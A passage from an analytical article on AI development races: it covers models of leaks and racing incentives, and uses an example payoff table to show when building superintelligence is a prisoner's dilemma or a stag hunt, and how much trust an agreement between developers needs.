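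Leaks weaken the incentive to race more directly. In Gan's model, laboratories stop racing altogether if they share every finding at once. A four-month delay before rivals catch up could still leave a reason to race, since that may be long enough to win large customers or raise money. Even if finishing first brought no advantage, the laboratories in the model would go somewhat faster than under a common rule, because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

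Arbel and Tokson discuss one possible exception, an AI system that improves itself so quickly that its owner's lead keeps growing. They doubt this will happen, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would limit growth. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but think it would be reckless to build it before anyone can make it safe. Their argument against calling AI development a "race" is therefore convincing for ordinary AI products but weakest for the systems that AI race models describe.

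### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma

Others accept that developers are racing but deny that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous it is. In the table, two equal developers each choose whether to build a superintelligent system. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth −1, a catastrophe is worth −9 to each developer, and both get 0 if neither builds.

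| Own choice, rival's choice | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Build, hold back | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Hold back, hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Build, build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Hold back, build | −1.40 | −2.6 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a developer prefers to build if its rival builds and to hold back if its rival holds back, so the game is a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the game changes at 10%. If a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, it would change at 50%.

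If this argument is right, a developer does not always gain by racing when everyone else holds back. An agreement is then more promising, because no developer that trusted the others to keep it would want to break it. The Strategic Preemption paper reached its bleaker result by assuming that the rival would never hold back.

Trust can still be hard to achieve. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, a developer in the example should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. At a 12% chance, it would have to be at least 81% sure. With more rivals, it has to trust all of them. If each of five rivals is 95% likely to keep an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all five keep it is 77%. Such an agreement would be easier to trust with fewer developers, or with evaluators who could tell each company what the others were doing.
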